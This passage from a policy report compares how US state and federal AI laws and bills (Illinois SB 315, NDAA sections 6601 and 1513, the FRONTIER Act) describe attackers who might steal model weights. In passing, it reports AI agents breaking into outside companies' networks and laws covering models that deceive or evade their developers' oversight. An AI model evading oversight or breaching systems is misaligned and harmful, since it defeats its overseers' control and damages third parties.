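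The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), a separate bill (SB 3312), would have directed the state's technology department to review the act's definitions and standards and recommend updates, which could have led to more detail later. The Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee in May 2026.

Senator Edly-Allen explained SB 315 mainly as a response to the absence of rules. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks increasing transparency*, she compared AI to the "Wild Wild West" and said the bill would set "clear expectations for transparency, accountability and public safety". Her emphasis on transparency is consistent with the preference for disclosure, and the identical wording is consistent with copying, so both could be explained without an objection to attacker tiers.

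SB 315 and Gounardes's bill on minimum standards both predate the disclosures later in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, so their wording cannot be a response to those events. The phrase "internal or external parties" also fits those events poorly, because it does not clearly include a model that copies its own weights, whereas the EU's Code counts models among possible insiders. New York and Illinois deal with such a model elsewhere, by requiring frameworks to cover the risk that a model used internally will get around its developer's oversight.

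The same laws might not require a developer to report that its AI agent broke into another company's network. Apart from theft of model weights, developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception against its developer's controls that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the agent copied files but did not deceive its developer or cause such harm, the break-in could fall outside all of these categories.

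## Federal measures on foreign attackers and AI developers, 2024 to 2026

Members of Congress can receive classified briefings on foreign intelligence services, and the Constitution puts the federal government in charge of foreign affairs. If secrecy or diplomatic caution kept state legislators from specifying attackers, federal measures would be likely to specify them more closely. In December 2025 Congress ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, to work on protecting AI from "nation-state adversaries", a phrase that the California, New York and Illinois laws do not contain. Congress did not place a general security duty on developers.

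### The NSA's "AI Security Playbook"

Four members of the U.S. House introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* on June 11, 2025. The bill would direct the NSA to write a "playbook" for defending the most advanced AI from theft. It defines threat actors as "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors capable of technology theft". The definition covers a foreign intelligence service and probably a rich criminal syndicate, and it names no country. Like SB 1047's definition, it does not specify the attacker's headcount or budget, so it does not separate RAND's OC4 from OC5.

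The bill comes closer to tiers in its list of what the playbook must contain. The NSA would have to identify "the levels of security, if any," that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing advanced AI. It would also have to describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment, with vetted staff and measures against espionage. RAND had written a year earlier that developers would need the national security community's help to reach SL5.

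The drafters almost certainly knew RAND's work. They told the NSA to collaborate with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to secure AI models against "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors", and RAND, which runs several such centres, fits that description. They probably left the levels undefined because they were commissioning a study and did not need to settle its answer in advance, rather than out of ignorance.

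Any levels named in the playbook would bind nobody, because the bill says that its instruction about them does not "authorize or require any regulatory or enforcement action". That provision would have reassured companies that feared the playbook might become a rule, as well as members of Congress who opposed regulation, though the bill does not say whom it was meant to reassure.

Senator Todd Young's version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), keeps nearly the same definition but calls for guidance against theft or sabotage by "foreign threat actors". It omits the instruction to identify levels of security.

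Congress enacted a shorter provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to develop guidance to defend AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". Congress dropped the phrase "other highly resourced actors", so the guidance does not extend to criminal syndicates, however well funded. It may have done so because the NSA mainly deals with foreign governments, but the section includes no explanation. The section also contains no levels and imposes no requirements on companies, which may work with the NSA voluntarily.

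All three texts provide for classified material. The House bill would allow a classified annex for detailed methods and intelligence assessments, alongside an unclassified part for the private sector. Young's bill would also allow a classified annex, and would require classified materials for briefing "service providers". The enacted section lets the NSA publish its guidance "at unclassified or classified levels".

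As in nuclear law, Congress described the attacker in the public text of these provisions and allowed only the supporting intelligence and some of the advice to be classified.

### What sponsors said about China

The House bill's sponsors included John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China. Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'* presented the bill as a response to Chinese threats, and ExecutiveGov's *House Bill to Address AI Security Vulnerabilities to Safeguard American Innovation* said it targeted espionage and cyberattacks, "particularly those coming from China". MacKenzie's *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed it as a way to strengthen AI laboratories' security against foreign adversaries.

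Moolenaar's own statement was less direct. He called AI "a strategic asset" and said that national security agencies needed the playbook to defend it from "malicious actors", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. FedScoop quoted a statement supporting the Senate version that mentioned preserving "America's technology advantages". These remarks give reasons for the NSA to help companies but do not address how capable an attacker companies should have to withstand. Members or witnesses were more likely to raise that question in the Select Committee's hearings than in a press release.

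Members of Congress named foreign adversaries in other AI proposals, so diplomatic caution may not explain why a bill from the leaders of a committee on China does not mention China. An amendment proposed in June 2026 listed, among the dangers of AI, that it might "be stolen, weaponized, trained, developed, or deployed by a covered nation" (U.S. Congress, 2026). The term "covered nation" comes from a defence procurement statute and means China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by late 2026 lawmakers were circulating a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

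One discussion draft may show some caution. The U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines "foreign adversary" as a covered nation for a list of duties, but the duties refer to a "foreign competitor", which the draft does not define there. Someone may have softened "adversary" to "competitor" and forgotten to delete the definition, or may have copied the definition from another bill. Either way, the duties concern which countries' AI systems a federal centre should study, and have little to do with thieves.

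There is also a practical reason not to name countries in security guidance. A company's defences have to stop intruders before anyone knows where they come from, and a list of four countries would leave out a capable intelligence service from a fifth. No sponsor gave this reason, but it makes the omission of countries much easier to understand than the omission of capability levels.

The executive branch also treated protection from foreign theft as work for its own agencies. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies as NSPM-11. It directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The version of the *Intelligence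 Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that a Senate committee reported in May would give more functions to the NSA centre responsible for AI security.

### Security levels for defence contractors

The defence act's other main provision on AI security can bind companies. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires, and to write it into procurement rules. The framework applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host those systems under an agreement with the department. The section covers model weights as part of a system, so a frontier developer that sells its model to the military could have to protect the weights to the department's standard.

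Section 1513 does not specify attackers' skill, budget or nationality. One heading reads "Highly capable cyber threat actors", but the text below it applies "highly capable" to the AI systems. The department must give priority to the most capable systems, which may be "of highest interest to cyber threat actors". The next paragraph requires security against the threat actors "described" in that one, which mentions only their possible interest in advanced AI.

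Under the paragraph headed "Security levels", the strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". These are the computer systems the government uses for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. Congress defined the highest level by reference to these existing systems and left the department to define the levels below it.

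This method has a practical advantage over describing an attacker, because officials already know how to protect national security systems and contractors can ask them. But it is inexact. RAND's benchmark for SL5 is the protection required for the government's most sensitive classified information, but many national security systems hold less sensitive material. A contractor might therefore meet the statute's top level and still be unable to stop an OC5 operation.

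The section also requires the department to build on the NIST 800 series of security publications and on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which the department already uses for contractors. That certification has three levels, and the highest is meant to counter advanced persistent threats. Because the certification already addressed capable attackers, the drafters may have seen no need to describe them again.

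Congress also made the requirements flexible by calling for security "proportional" to the national security or foreign policy risk from theft or tampering. The Secretary must tailor the rules narrowly, consider their costs, and weigh the harm from slowing AI development against the benefit of better security. These instructions protect contractors from excessive demands, which is consistent with lobbying, but the department also has its own reasons to limit cost and delay because it pays for the systems. The section required an update to the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by mid-June 2026.

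Section 1513 directs the department to base its priorities on "risk assessments and threat reporting". Some of that material would be classified, so officials use classified information when they write the framework, though the section does not provide for a classified annex.

Congress described attackers more precisely than California did in SB 53, but hardly more precisely than California had in SB 1047. Two drafts of the EU's Code of Practice were more exact than any of these provisions because they adopted one of RAND's security levels, so Congress's access to secret information did not lead it to write the most exact public text.

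### Export rules and lists of countries

The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 used export controls to address theft. It restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It attached security conditions to some export permissions, because chips or weights held abroad may end up with someone the government did not approve. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

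The rule sorted countries into groups, with the easiest terms for close allies and the hardest for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The groups determined where a company could send its weights. People often called them "tiers", but they were unrelated to attacker tiers. A thief from China might be a student with a laptop or a large intelligence unit, so a developer cannot tell from the country alone which to prepare for.

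Export law has to identify destinations, so a federal agency will name countries in export rules despite any diplomatic concerns. The diffusion rule is further evidence that federal agencies can write about hostile states in AI regulation. It is weak evidence about why a general security duty would leave out an attacker's skill and resources, because people writing an export rule don't have to decide whether to specify them.

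### Bills to regulate frontier developers

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft. In July they introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both measures would require large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Both also call for information about "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

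That clause is even less specific about attackers than California's, which includes the words "by internal or external parties". The table compares it with the federal texts on defence and intelligence.

| | Attacker described | Country named | Security levels | Classified material | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House playbook bill, June 2025 | "Nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors" | No | NSA identifies levels that need government involvement | Annex allowed | The NSA |
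| Young's Senate bill, 2025 | "Foreign threat actors", defined much as in the House bill | No | None | Annex allowed; classified briefing materials required | The NSA |
| Section 6601, enacted December 2025 | "Nation-state adversaries" | No | None | Guidance may be classified | The NSA |
| Section 1513, enacted December 2025 | "Cyber threat actors" | No | Unnumbered; the highest similar to national security systems | No annex | The Department of Defense and, through its rules, contractors |
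| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None in the clause on weights | No | Regulations set minimum requirements for frameworks | Developers may redact for national security | Large frontier developers |

Seven months after Congress legislated about nation-state adversaries, two of its members proposed a general law on developers that returned to general wording, probably largely because its drafters copied from state law. The words "unauthorized modification or transfer" also appear in California's SB 53, and the bill's list of subjects for a framework closely follows California's. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the bill's clause displacing state law is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Drafters who meant to replace those laws had good reason to start from their text.

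The sponsors described the bill as a disclosure and oversight measure. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said it required "transparency, independent evaluation, and timely reporting of serious safety incidents" while preserving American innovation. He also wanted developers to have "clear rules of the road". Specifying which attackers developers must withstand would have served that aim, but his quoted remarks do not mention theft of model weights.

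Another possible reason is that members of Congress who write commercial regulation left foreign espionage to colleagues on the intelligence and defence committees. The House referred the playbook bill to its intelligence committee, and section 1513 requires reports to the defence committees. Under the FRONTIER Act, a yearly report on the market for outside assessors would go to the commerce committees. These assignments are consistent with that explanation, but no sponsor has given it as a reason.

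The FRONTIER Act would nevertheless create an office that could describe attackers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, covering every subject on the list, and review them at least once a year. The requirements could include a minimum attacker tier, or at least a duty to disclose which attackers a developer has prepared for. New York's office has no such clear power over minimum security. However, Trahan's office calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", and a developer could argue that the power to set requirements for a framework's contents does not extend to how strong the developer's defences must be.

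The largest developers would also need an assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation, which would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk includes harm to which a developer's "storage" of a model materially contributes. If a model could help build a biological weapon, the assessor could not estimate the danger of keeping its weights on a particular network without considering who might break in. The bill does not specify an attacker, so the assessor would have to choose one for its analysis.

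Under the bill, an applicant for a licence must explain how its methods will "keep pace" with technological change, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. The bill sets the computing threshold at 10^26 operations and lets the Under Secretary raise it, much as the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the Act's threshold.

The federal bill would produce better evidence about attackers than the state laws in one respect, because it counts unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident even when it causes no death or injury. If a foreign service secretly copied a model, the developer would have to report the theft after discovering it, and the Under Secretary could learn which defences had failed. California and New York would usually receive no report of such a theft under their own incident provisions.

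Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes H.R. 9917, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the platform Hugging Face. A shutdown power is useful against a system its developer still controls, but it would not reach a copy running on a thief's computers.

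Lau and colleagues report that by late November 2026 Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. The reported changes would add more incident reporting and new disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors. According to Broadband Breakfast, her revised summary would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, but she had not yet published bill text. The reported changes do not include a description of attackers, but they would leave states free to require developers to disclose which attackers they had planned for. The July version would probably have prevented this because it bars new state transparency requirements on catastrophic risk.

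President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. It has even less legal force. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that the companies would police themselves. As with Illinois's audits, an auditor could check security against a particular attacker only if the company or someone else had specified one.

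### Limits on states in foreign affairs

The Supreme Court has struck down state laws that interfere with foreign policy, a constraint Congress does not face. A cautious drafter might worry that a state statute about foreign intelligence services would also be struck down. Three decisions set out the main limits.

In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court considered an Oregon law that let people living abroad inherit only if their country gave Americans similar rights and would let the heirs keep the property. The heirs in the case lived in East Germany. The law required Oregon's judges to inquire into how foreign governments treated property and whether their officials could be believed. The Court held that this intruded on foreign affairs, even though no federal statute or treaty conflicted with the law.

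*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) rested on a narrower ground. Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma. Congress then imposed its own sanctions and gave the President discretion to adjust them. The Court held that the state law was an obstacle to the federal law because the President could not lift the pressure Massachusetts was applying.

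The third case involved a California law that required insurers to publish information about policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. The President had negotiated agreements with European governments that favoured voluntary settlement. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court ruled five to four that California's law conflicted with the President's foreign policy. A state law can therefore conflict with federal foreign policy even if it only requires companies to disclose information.

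None of these decisions clearly prevents a state from describing attackers by their capability. A law requiring developers to withstand an attack by 100 skilled people with $10 million would avoid the fault in *Zschernig*, because judges would not have to assess any foreign government. It would regulate the security of companies doing business in the state, as California's data protection law has done since 2004. A law that named China's intelligence services would be legally riskier, especially if a court had to decide whether they were responsible for a particular theft.

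*Crosby* and *Garamendi* would matter more if the federal government adopted a policy that a state's requirement obstructed. Section 6601 is unlikely to be such a policy, because the guidance it orders imposes no duties on companies. Section 1513 covers only systems that the Department of Defense acquires. An act of Congress that expressly displaced state law, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would, is a much more direct threat to an attacker tier in state law than the foreign affairs cases are.

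Drafters, committee staff and governors in California, New York and Illinois did not refer to these cases when they explained the wording. OpenAI came closest when it appealed to national security in 2024, but it was arguing against SB 1047 as a whole. Constitutional caution may be one reason state laws leave out attackers, but this explanation has no documentary support.
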